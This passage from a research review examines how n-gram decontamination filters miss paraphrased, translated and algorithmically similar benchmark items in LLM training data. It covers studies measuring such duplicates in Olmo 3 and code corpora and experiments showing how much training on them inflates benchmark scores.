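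Finally, the parts of an item can be in separate documents, as when an exam paper and its answer key are on different web pages. K2-Horizon's filter gives a document that copies only the question a lower score than one that copies the whole item. An answer key that lists only "18" for Janet's problem contains no text for the filter to match. To benefit, the model has to connect the pieces during training, which the evidence suggests is hard. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on small scattered pieces of a text, the models mostly failed to reproduce it. But answering a question requires less than reciting a passage, so this result does not rule out some benefit.

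Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common several of these forms are. They took 2,350 pairs, each a test item and a semantic duplicate from Olmo 3's training data, and had a language model assign each pair to one form.

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces (1,150 pairs) | MBPP (1,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
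| Other programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Other natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, with the same logic reversed | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first four rows cover the same problem in other words or another language. Together they make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs, so a filter that recognized every paraphrase and translation would still miss about 70% of these duplicates. The largest category, different problems that use the same algorithm, is also the most debatable, because a teacher might consider such problems practice. The researchers found the pairs by comparing embeddings, which may favour some forms of duplicate over others. Both benchmarks also consist of programming tasks, and the mix could be quite different for a test of factual knowledge.

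### Why a different n does not help

Shorter n-grams catch more edited copies. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares n-grams of 8, 10, 13 and 20 on a range of benchmarks and models. In almost every case, values above 8 missed examples that appeared to have raised the model's score. In the deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues, the most effective filter also used the shortest n-grams, removing any 5-gram match. The few passages that the retrained model could still complete were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, while weaker filters had also left famous quotations. Even so, the researchers conclude that it is difficult to find one value of n that works for all texts.

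Both results concern text that still shares short runs of words with the original. A filter can match the Janet paraphrase only if n is 4 or less. At n = 4, the paraphrase contains two of the original's 48 different 4-grams, or about 4%. A blog post about someone who bakes "muffins for her friends" and sells jam "at the farmers' market" would match equally well.

Some unrelated questions share more wording than true duplicates do. Any n short enough to catch the Janet paraphrase also flags the two MMLU questions on group theory, because their answer options are identical. The problems about Emil and Diane fall between these two pairs, sharing the eight-word run "What is the sum of the ages of". A strict 8-gram rule would flag them, but only because of this stock phrase, which could appear in any puzzle about ages.

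Raising the threshold does not solve this, because the filter would avoid the false alarms at n = 4 but also miss the paraphrase, whose overlap is only 4%. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the 2-gram and 3-gram overlap between test items and duplicates they had generated. In most cases, this separated duplicates from other pairs less well than comparing embeddings did.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes hybrid filters that combine n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It calls them promising but not universally applicable. The Janet texts look much more alike on this measure, since 30 of the original's 52 words appear in the paraphrase in the same order. But a filter that computes the subsequence only for texts that already share a 13-gram will never examine the paraphrase. Computing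 it for every pair of training text and test item would be slower than an index lookup.

No value of n lets the filter catch translations. A German version of Janet's problem would share little with the English one except her name and the numerals. A developer could translate the benchmark into German and search for that version, but two translators rarely choose the same words throughout. The filter would still have to detect a paraphrase, this time in German.

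## How much benchmark content remains in filtered corpora

To estimate how many reworded test questions an n-gram filter missed, researchers have to search the filtered data again by another method. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has published the data.

In these searches, the share of benchmark items that have a duplicate in the corpus can differ greatly from the share of training documents that duplicate an item. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA searched its post-training data for both copies and paraphrases and removed 20,671 examples. These made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 questions, or 6.0% of those in the 30 benchmarks checked.

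### Early searches of code corpora

In 2023 Yang and colleagues searched eleven open training sets for reworded benchmark items. For each item, they retrieved the training texts with the closest embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. In the searches where they report how many texts they retrieved, it was one per item. GPT-4 then judged whether each text was a reworded version of the item. For HumanEval, which has 164 items, they found the following.

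| Training set | Documents searched | HumanEval items with a reworded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | 500,000 | 31 (18.9%) |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | 500,000 | 26 (15.9%) |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample of its GitHub code) | 1,625,000 | 14 (8.5%) |
| CodeExercise-Python | 27,000 | 26 (15.9%) |
| CodeAlpaca | 20,000 | 21 (12.8%) |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | 78,300 | 13 (7.9%) |

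The first three are large pre-training corpora, and each full corpus must contain at least as many duplicates as its sample. The rates varied more outside programming. A subset of Flan contained reworded versions of 0.5% of MMLU's questions, while MathInstruct, a fine-tuning collection that draws on MATH's training split, contained 15.4% of the MATH test set.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for benchmark solutions instead of questions in 95 GB of GitHub code from The Pile, an older open corpus, and 60 GB of Python files from The Stack. They compared each reference solution with every stretch of code of the same length by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. They then ran the 500 closest programs through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for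 students' code that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names and layout. They counted a solution as seen if either measure gave a perfect score of 100.

By this standard, The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's. The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's and 20.8% of MBPP's, even though its developers had already removed string matches with both benchmarks.

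Some of these matches are accidental. One MBPP solution counts the positive numbers in a list, and Dolos gave a perfect similarity score to a program that counts values of zero or below. Another reference solution only returns n − 1, so it unsurprisingly appears many times in the corpus. The search also missed real duplicates, because it looked for only one solution per problem and skipped other programming languages. Both studies report 31 HumanEval items for The Stack, probably by coincidence, since they searched different amounts of data for different things.

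Searching the same data for exact question text gives very different results. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table of exact-match rates, lists 0.0% for both HumanEval and MBPP in The Pile. In the table's seven other web corpora, the rates are at most 0.6% for HumanEval and 1.8% for MBPP.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched more text than either of these studies, about 260 GB of the data behind Olmo 3. They took a random 1% of the main pre-training mix and 1% of the mid-training mix, sampled so as to keep the proportions of the sources. They also took all the post-training data: two million fine-tuning examples, 260,000 preference pairs (a better and a worse response to the same request) and 169,000 reinforcement learning prompts. (One per cent of the 6 terabytes they list for the main mix would be only 60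 GB. But the mix's name refers to 6 trillion tokens, and at about four bytes per token a 1% sample would be some 240 GB.)

They cut this text into chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens and computed an embedding for each, which took about two days on eight high-end GPUs. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every chunk and every benchmark item. This is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and it equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

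For each MBPP and CodeForces item, the researchers took the most similar 0.1% of chunks in each of the five datasets and selected either the top 100 or a random 100 of them. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each selected chunk was a semantic duplicate of the item, and used the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the chunks judged to be duplicates. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, they inspected the closest matches themselves.

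| Benchmark | Test items | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 | Semantic duplicates of every item |
| CodeForces | 468 | Semantic duplicates of 75.9% of items |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | Exact copies of at least 49.5% of items; few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | 250 | No duplicates |

All five datasets contained MBPP duplicates. CodeForces duplicates were most common in the main pre-training mix, the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs, and easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

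For MuSR, the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing that resembled its murder mysteries. This is good evidence that the post-training data contains no such text, because they searched all of it. The evidence is weaker for the pre-training data, because they searched only a 1% sample, which easily misses rare texts. If 100 copies of a MuSR story were scattered through the whole mix, the sample would have a 37% chance of containing none of them.

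Spiesberger and colleagues describe their percentages as lower bounds. They searched only a sample of the pre-training data, examined only the closest matches, and used a judge that tended to miss true duplicates. However, false alarms raise the percentages. A CodeForces problem counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any one of up to 500 candidates, so rare mistakes add up. The researchers confirmed 1,150 CodeForces pairs. If the judge read 500 candidates for each of the 468 problems, a false-alarm rate of half a percent would be enough to produce that many.

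The second check by a stronger model makes this less of a worry, as does the pattern of accepted pairs. Almost none of the least similar candidates were accepted as duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those with a similarity above 0.8. The claim of a lower bound still depends on the second model being very accurate.

The researchers also estimate how often duplicates of a particular MBPP task occur. About 40% of the chunks in the top 0.1% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They use this rate to set the proportion of duplicates in one of their fine-tuning experiments. The rate seems too high for the corpus as a whole. Across 257 tasks, it would mean that roughly one text in ten duplicates a task, or somewhat fewer if some texts duplicate several, which is hard to believe of general web pages. It is more plausible for fine-tuning data with a lot of beginner-level Python.

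### The ZebraLogic leak

The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic. Among puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%.

Any n-gram filter with ZebraLogic in its index should have caught these ZebraLogic items, so the team probably left some of the training data unfiltered. *Olmo 3* describes using its decon tool on the mid-training data and the long documents added afterwards. The team has since fixed the error.

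The leak may have affected a published score. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on preference pairs and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the test puzzles probably explains the last increase. That is plausible, but the score rose more than twice as much during preference training, and they found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the preference data. Ordinary improvement in reasoning could therefore account for some of the final 4.5 points too.

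### Published filters on known duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many confirmed duplicates the usual filters would have caught. They rebuilt the decontamination procedures of several model releases, added some standard methods, and ran them all on the confirmed pairs from MBPP and CodeForces.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
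| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (Jaccard 0.8 or more) with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, similarity 0.8 or more | not run | 0.20% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The GPT-4 rule did best, though it still left more than 93% of the CodeForces pairs in place. Claude Opus 4.5's procedure, which uses longer n-grams, caught far fewer. The two methods made for code did no better on MBPP, even though one of them compares embeddings. (The researchers did not run these two on CodeForces because its samples are mostly ordinary text.)

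How bad these results are depends on what one expects a filter to catch. Most of the CodeForces pairs are different problems that share an algorithm, and no text filter was designed to find those. Only about 27% of the pairs, or some 310, restate the same problem. All the filters together removed about 125 pairs, so they caught at most 40% of these restatements. About 176 pairs are nearly identical in wording, so at least 50 of those passed every filter.

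The test also has a selection effect, because the Olmo team had already filtered its mid-training data and removed the copies that were easiest to detect. This probably makes little difference, since the search included only a 1% sample of that data. Olmo 3's own procedure still removed 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs, which is consistent with the team having applied it to only part of the training data. The test excludes any duplicates that the embedding search failed to retrieve.

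### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference between studies comes from how many candidates the researchers examined. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they looked only at the closest match, and for 75.9% when they looked at the top 100 from each dataset. For MBPP, the share rose from about 90% to 100%. Yang and colleagues would probably have reported higher rates if they had examined more candidates per item, although checking more candidates also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

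More text means more duplicates, but the kind of text also matters. Riddell and colleagues found almost six times as many MBPP solutions in The Stack as in The Pile, although they searched a smaller volume of text from The Stack. That text was all Python, the language of the benchmark. Exact-match rates can vary even more. For GSM8K, Infini-gram mini lists rates of 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3% in three successive web crawls from 2025. The middle crawl probably included one or more pages that reproduce most of the test set.

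Some tasks are so common that duplicates are unavoidable. The duplicates of MBPP tasks in Olmo 3's data include an exercise on picking the even numbers out of a list and a Java program that reverses the vowels in a word. Code like this is common in tutorials, homework and ordinary software, and most of the people who wrote it had presumably never heard of MBPP. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues note in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier draft of their paper, that semantic duplicates can come from people independently inventing similar examples.

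The 100% for MBPP means that a model has probably seen every MBPP task in some form, so the benchmark cannot measure how it handles unfamiliar ones. The figure doesn't show that anyone leaked the benchmark, and a developer who deleted every duplicate would also delete a good part of the web's introductory programming material. The 75.9% for CodeForces is more surprising, because those problems have long and specific statements.

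That figure, however, depends on a broad definition. For CodeForces, Spiesberger and colleagues gave the judge looser instructions than their own definition of a semantic duplicate, which let it accept a training problem that shares the key insight or solves a significant part of the test problem. If only near copies, paraphrases and translations counted, the 310 or so pairs in those groups could cover at most two thirds of the problems, and the real share would be lower because some problems have several such duplicates.

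How a match is defined matters just as much with edit distance and Dolos scores. When Riddell and colleagues lowered the required similarity score from 100 to above 90, the share of HumanEval with a match in The Stack rose from 18.9% to 39.6%. Above 80, it was 63.4%. They consider programs no longer similar at a score of about 70, so the figures for the lower thresholds probably include many programs that only resemble the solution.

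Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, applied eight removal rules to the same data, sixteen open mathematics datasets for reinforcement learning with 1.67 million problems in all. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 and four sets of competition problems. Four of the rules show the range:

| Rule | Problems removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or near-exact match | 82 | 0.005% |
| Exact match or high n-gram overlap | 1,021 | 0.061% |
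| Mainly an LLM judge's verdict on candidate pairs | 1,314 | 0.079% |
| High n-gram overlap or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 0.960% |

The last rule removes almost 200 times as many problems as the first, but most of the removed problems that Xin checked by hand were different from the benchmark problems they matched. Xin also counts a problem as clean if it shares a benchmark problem's template but has different numbers and a different answer, while Spiesberger and colleagues would count many such problems as semantic duplicates. Readers therefore need to know the removal rule and the definition of contamination to interpret a contamination rate.

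### Closed corpora and synthetic data

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, but they can look for traces of it in the models' output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models on 20 benchmarks by letting each model keep writing after it had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA (graduate-level science questions). DeepSeek's model reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA. None of the four models reproduced any MATH-500 items.

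The match has to include the reference answer. ERNIE's model, which reproduced nearly all of HumanEval, reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, an extended version with the same problems but new reference solutions. A model trained on paraphrases of an entire benchmark could score zero, so the test does not measure semantic duplicates.

The same researchers also found signs of leaked test content in post-training. They gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has hidden tests. An automatic judge found that the model stated requirements found in the hidden tests but not in its instructions on nine tasks, compared with one for the older Kimi K3. A search for the text of the questions would miss this kind of leak because it involves the grading rules.

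Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's training data. Closed corpora are often larger, and developers now deliberately rephrase text at scale, while Olmo 3's pre-training data contains relatively little rephrased text. But some developers, including NVIDIA, also filter by meaning, and others could do so without disclosing it. NVIDIA's 6.0% is not directly comparable with the figures for Olmo 3, because its judge removed only severe cases and most of its 30 benchmarks are different. The rate in closed corpora is unknown and could be higher or lower than in Olmo 3.

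There is little evidence about deliberately rephrased data either. None of these searches measured semantic duplicates in a large corpus of rephrased web text. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found reworded versions of 21 HumanEval items in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The RedPajama sample had 14 in 1.6 million documents. Part of the difference arises because CodeAlpaca consists of short programming tasks much like HumanEval's. The comparison also overstates the difference in density, because the count of affected items cannot exceed 164, the size of HumanEval, however many duplicates a corpus contains.

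Rephrasing could considerably increase the number of duplicates, since ten rephrasings of a page that quotes a test question may add ten semantic duplicates. As with translations, filtering the original pages first would prevent this for exact quotations. It would not help when a model writes exercises from scratch, because a model prompted for simple Python tasks will eventually produce some that are also in benchmarks, such as computing the volume of a sphere.

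## How much training on reworded questions raises scores

Reworded test questions in a corpus distort benchmark scores only if training on them helps models answer the originals. Researchers measure this by fine-tuning a model on paraphrases, translations or other variants of test questions, then testing it on the originals. The gains range from zero to more than 70 percentage points. The largest come from the least realistic experiments, in which the model trains on little besides these variants.

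### Training on nothing but paraphrases

In 2023, Yang and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase whole test sets, including the question about Janet's ducks. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and its programming version, CodeLlama, on the paraphrases. They trained on the MMLU paraphrases for 16 epochs (passes through the data).

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on paraphrases |
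|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 82.0% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 7B | 32.9% | 67.7% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

After training on reworded test questions, the larger models, with 13 billion parameters, scored about as well as GPT-4, whose HumanEval score was 67.0%. Models trained on exact copies of the GSM8K or HumanEval tests scored 100%.

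Gains were larger when the training data kept more of the original item. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased only the MMLU questions and left the answer options unchanged, the 13B model reached 89.9%. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B scored 48.2% after training on solutions translated into C. It scored 67.1% after training on solutions in five other programming languages together, compared with 81.1% with reworded Python solutions.

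These scores are an upper bound on how much paraphrases raise scores in practice. Every test question had a paraphrase in the training set, the set contained nothing else, and the model trained on it many times. In a real corpus, a paraphrase of a test question is one document among millions, and the model may train on it only once. The experiment also had no held-out items, so it can't show whether the models became better at arithmetic or programming.

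### Translated tests

Training on translated questions has a similar but less reliable effect. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated three multiple-choice tests into seven languages. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B on one translated test at a time for 36 epochs, then tested the models in English.

Llama 3's score on MMLU rose from 63.8% to between 65.3% (after training on a German translation) and 80.6% (after training on a Spanish one). On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 42.0% to between 82% and 95%. Most of MathQA's answer options are numbers, which stay the same in translation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 7 of the 14 runs on translated questions lowered the English score. Yao and colleagues suspect that the translations, made by Llama 3 8B itself, were poor. Training in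 European languages usually carried over to English better than training in Asian ones, perhaps because European languages share more word fragments with English.

A further test suggests that much of the gain was memorization. For each MMLU question, the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This makes a question easier for anyone who understands it, because the new options are mostly irrelevant to it. The original Llama 3 improved from 63.8% to 90.1%. The copy trained on the Spanish test fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, and the copy trained on the French test fell from 79.2% to 36.5%. These copies had apparently learned to recognize correct answers without firmly linking them to their questions.

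Tests for recitation did not detect contamination in the models trained on translations. Yao and colleagues checked whether Llama 3 would write out MMLU's answer options after seeing the question. The copy trained on the English test scored 73%, while the copies trained on translations scored below 5%, less than the original model's 10%. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), a follow-up with Arabic corpora, therefore looks for signs of contamination in how a model handles the same benchmark in different languages.

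### Test questions mixed with ordinary data

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, came closer to real fine-tuning by mixing a small set of benchmark items into a general collection of instructions and responses. In their main runs, each leaked item appeared three times. They compared this model with one trained on the same amount of general data and no benchmark items. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they trained on the original wording and tested on paraphrases.

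The table gives the gain over the clean model in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Leaked items | Paraphrases of leaked items | Other items from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral 7B | +44.1 | +44.1 | +6.9 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 | +23.5 | +20.1 | +7.1 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | +34.5 | +33.6 | +12.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B | +68.9 | +72.2 | +59.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 | +42.1 | +42.1 | +31.3 |
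| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | +51.2 | +51.4 | +47.6 |

Rewording a question cost the contaminated models almost nothing, so whatever they had stored was not tied to its exact words.

The last column shows the gain on questions that the models had not trained on in any form. It is modest for MMLU and very large for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A likely reason is that TruthfulQA's questions resemble each other. A model can learn from a few of them to avoid the popular answer, whereas training on an MMLU question about anatomy helps little with one about contract law. A leak can therefore raise scores on questions that never leaked, by an amount that depends on the benchmark.

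### Seen and unseen halves

Spiesberger and colleagues designed their main experiments to separate these effects. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original wording of both halves. A gain on only the seen half would suggest that the model had memorized particular items, while an equal gain on the unseen half would mean it had learned something about the whole benchmark.

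For each benchmark, they also tested the model on a control benchmark that should require a related skill but uses different material. The controls were TrueDetective (detective stories) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the gain shallow generalization.

Olmo 3 Instruct does not reason at length before it answers, so the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write step-by-step solutions for the training examples. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 scored 66.0% on MuSR, 36.9% on ZebraLogic and 46.4% on MBPP. The table shows the changes from these scores in percentage points.

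| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | New stories from the same facts | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR | New stories with the innocent suspect's facts changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Clues reordered, categories replaced | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
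| ZebraLogic | Reordered, replaced and paraphrased | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP | Paraphrased tasks with new Python solutions | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, the gain was about 20 points for every form of duplicate, and it was the same on the seen and unseen halves. If Olmo 3 had memorized the culprits, it would have done better on the seen stories, so it seems to have learned how to work through this type of murder mystery. Part of the gain probably came from imitating a better solver, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the solutions and scores 91.6% on these stories. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, Olmo 3 reached about 82% instead of about 86%.

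The flat control score is weak evidence that the new skill was narrow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%. A test this hard for the model may not show a moderate improvement in reasoning about crime stories.

On ZebraLogic, training on semantic duplicates gave no clear benefit, and training on the most heavily altered puzzles lowered scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that changing the categories also changed Claude's solutions, so the training examples no longer resembled the test closely enough. Olmo 3 had also already trained on exact copies of about half of these puzzles during reinforcement learning, so it had seen many of the items treated as unseen and may have had less room to improve.

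Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks helped mostly on the seen half, as one would expect from memorization, while semantic duplicates helped on both halves. The semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. The HumanEval gain doesn't fit the researchers' own definition of shallow generalization. It may have come from the way the training data was written, since Claude had produced several different solutions to each task with a comment above every line, much like a short programming course.

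The MBPP gains are also less certain than those on MuSR. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5 points, and gains of 7 to 9 points could partly be chance. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because the scores before and after training come from the same questions, but MuSR's 20-point gain is far too large to be chance either way.

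### Training at an estimated natural rate

In the experiments above, duplicates made up most or all of the relevant training data. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a smaller share. They estimated that each MBPP task has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples in Olmo 3's data, and they applied this rate to MuSR. They had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's post-training data, so they could fully control the model's exposure to them.

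The researchers took 10,000 clean examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen stories. A comparison set contained 500 exact copies instead. They trained three base models (models without post-training) on each set for ten epochs and sampled 20 answers to every question. The scores after the tenth epoch were as follows.

| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
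|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Qwen models memorized the exact copies almost perfectly, but these copies raised their scores on the unseen half about as much as semantic duplicates did. Removing only exact copies would have prevented the near-perfect scores on the seen half but left a gain of 10 points or more on both halves.

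The result for Olmo 3 is the least secure. After five epochs, the model trained on duplicates scored no better on the unseen half than the clean model (56.5% and 57.4%). By the tenth epoch, its score had risen about 6 points and the clean model's had fallen about 6, so roughly half of the final gap comes from the clean model getting worse. The p-value of 0.037 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The Qwen results are stronger. For Qwen3.5, the gap on the unseen half was already 12.6 points after five epochs.

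Each MuSR mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. The clean Olmo 3 model therefore did no better than chance, and the Qwen models started only slightly above it. A few hundred worked examples may mainly teach models at this level how to do the task at all, which a developer's finished model could usually do already.

The amount of duplicated material is also less realistic than it sounds. The rate comes from MBPP, whose short programming exercises are far more common than murder mysteries, and even for MBPP it looks too high for the corpus as a whole. The researchers duplicated all 125 stories at once, which made MuSR 5% of the training data. Over ten epochs, the model went through 40 training examples based on each seen story. The experiment shows that a test's material can raise scores even when it makes up only 5% of the fine-tuning data, but not that published MuSR scores are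 10 points too high.

The controls again leave it unclear how narrow the gains were. On TrueDetective, Olmo 3 stayed near chance, but the Qwen3 model trained on duplicates improved modestly, so some of what it learned may have carried over.

### Leaked facts that no one could work out

A model trained on MuSR stories can improve by getting better at murder mysteries. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ruled out this kind of improvement by building 2,048 database and programming tasks that reasoning cannot solve. In one type of Python task, the model must complete a function that selects all records whose value is at least some threshold, which can be 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private register lists the right threshold for each task under an arbitrary key. The task includes the key but no clue to the threshold, so a model without access to the register can only guess and will score about 25%.

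For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters on the same general material. Adapter A also received the register entries for half of the tasks, and adapter B received those for the other half. Every task therefore has one score from an adapter that saw its entry and one from an adapter that didn't. Singh measured the effect of the leak as the average difference between the two scores. Because both scores come from the same tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the result.

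Singh then repeated the test with paraphrased tasks, and again with restructured tasks, in which the tables, columns or data fields had new names. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Type of task | Original task | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database (SQL) | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database (SQL) | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
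| Gemma 4 31B | Python | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |
| Mean | | +6.3 | +6.3 | +4.1 |

All twelve effects are positive, and all 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Paraphrasing made almost no difference to the size of the effect. Restructuring reduced the effect by more than a third on average, but only in two of the four combinations of model and task type.

This resistance to rewording is less surprising here than it would be for real test questions, because the key stays the same in all three versions. A model that has memorized the link between key and value can ignore the rest of the text. Janet's problem has no such key, so to benefit from a paraphrase of it, a model has to recognize the situation or work through the arithmetic.

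The size of the effects also depends on the experiment's settings. Each register entry appeared 64 times in training (32 times in each of two formats), but Singh ran the adapters at between 28% and 44% of their full strength. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. Singh presents the results as effects of a controlled exposure, not as an estimate for leaks on the web. The comparison is useful because the adapters had no skill to learn that would help with the choice, so the whole gain is contamination.

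### When practice becomes contamination

Most researchers would call a paraphrased test question with its answer contamination, but they disagree about training problems that share only a method with the test. For example, the same formula solves the GSM8K problems about Emil's and Diane's families, but the numbers differ. Yang and colleagues worry that models trained on such pairs will memorize the solution and do poorly on problems with a different structure, but they leave open whether the pairs count as contamination. One could reply that a pupil who practises on Diane's problem and then solves Emil's has learned some algebra, and that Diane's problem comes from GSM8K's training split, which is intended for training.

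Several published definitions of contamination would classify the case differently. Chai and colleagues include "domain-level contamination", in which the training data come from the same distribution as the test. By that standard, GSM8K's training split contaminates its test set. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* defines contamination by whether the model has seen related information sufficient to point towards the correct answer. Diane's problem might meet that definition because it supplies the whole method, but a good algebra textbook might meet it too.

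Yao and colleagues define contamination as knowledge of the test data that does not generalize, however the model acquired it. Researchers can check for it by training a model on Diane's problem and then testing it on age puzzles that need another formula. But nobody can classify a training document just by reading it, because the same paraphrase could be contamination for a model that memorizes the answer and useful practice for one that learns the method. The definition is therefore little help to a developer who has to decide what to delete before training.

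Spiesberger and colleagues tried to show that duplicates have an effect that merely similar text does not. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark items. MuSR scores barely changed (from 66.0% to 68.6% in one run and 65.3% in another), MBPP rose by only 2.4 points, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. The researchers conclude that similarity of topic does not explain the gains from duplicates.

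That conclusion is sound for loosely related text, but the comparison leaves out the most important case, which is new problems that closely resemble the benchmark's. The texts closest to MuSR included no murder mysteries of its kind, and those closest to ZebraLogic were mostly much easier puzzles. A developer who wants a higher MuSR score would write new mysteries of the same type. The unseen half of MuSR comes close to testing this. None of the training stories duplicated those items, but the score still rose by 20 points. Training on the same kind of problem was therefore enough to raise the MuSR score, and duplicating particular items added nothing measurable. A filter that removed every duplicate of a test item but kept hundreds of new mysteries would probably not have prevented the gain.

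This sort of practice is widespread. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training or choosing a data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. They say this is "not a malpractice", unlike training on the test data, but show that it distorts comparisons between models.

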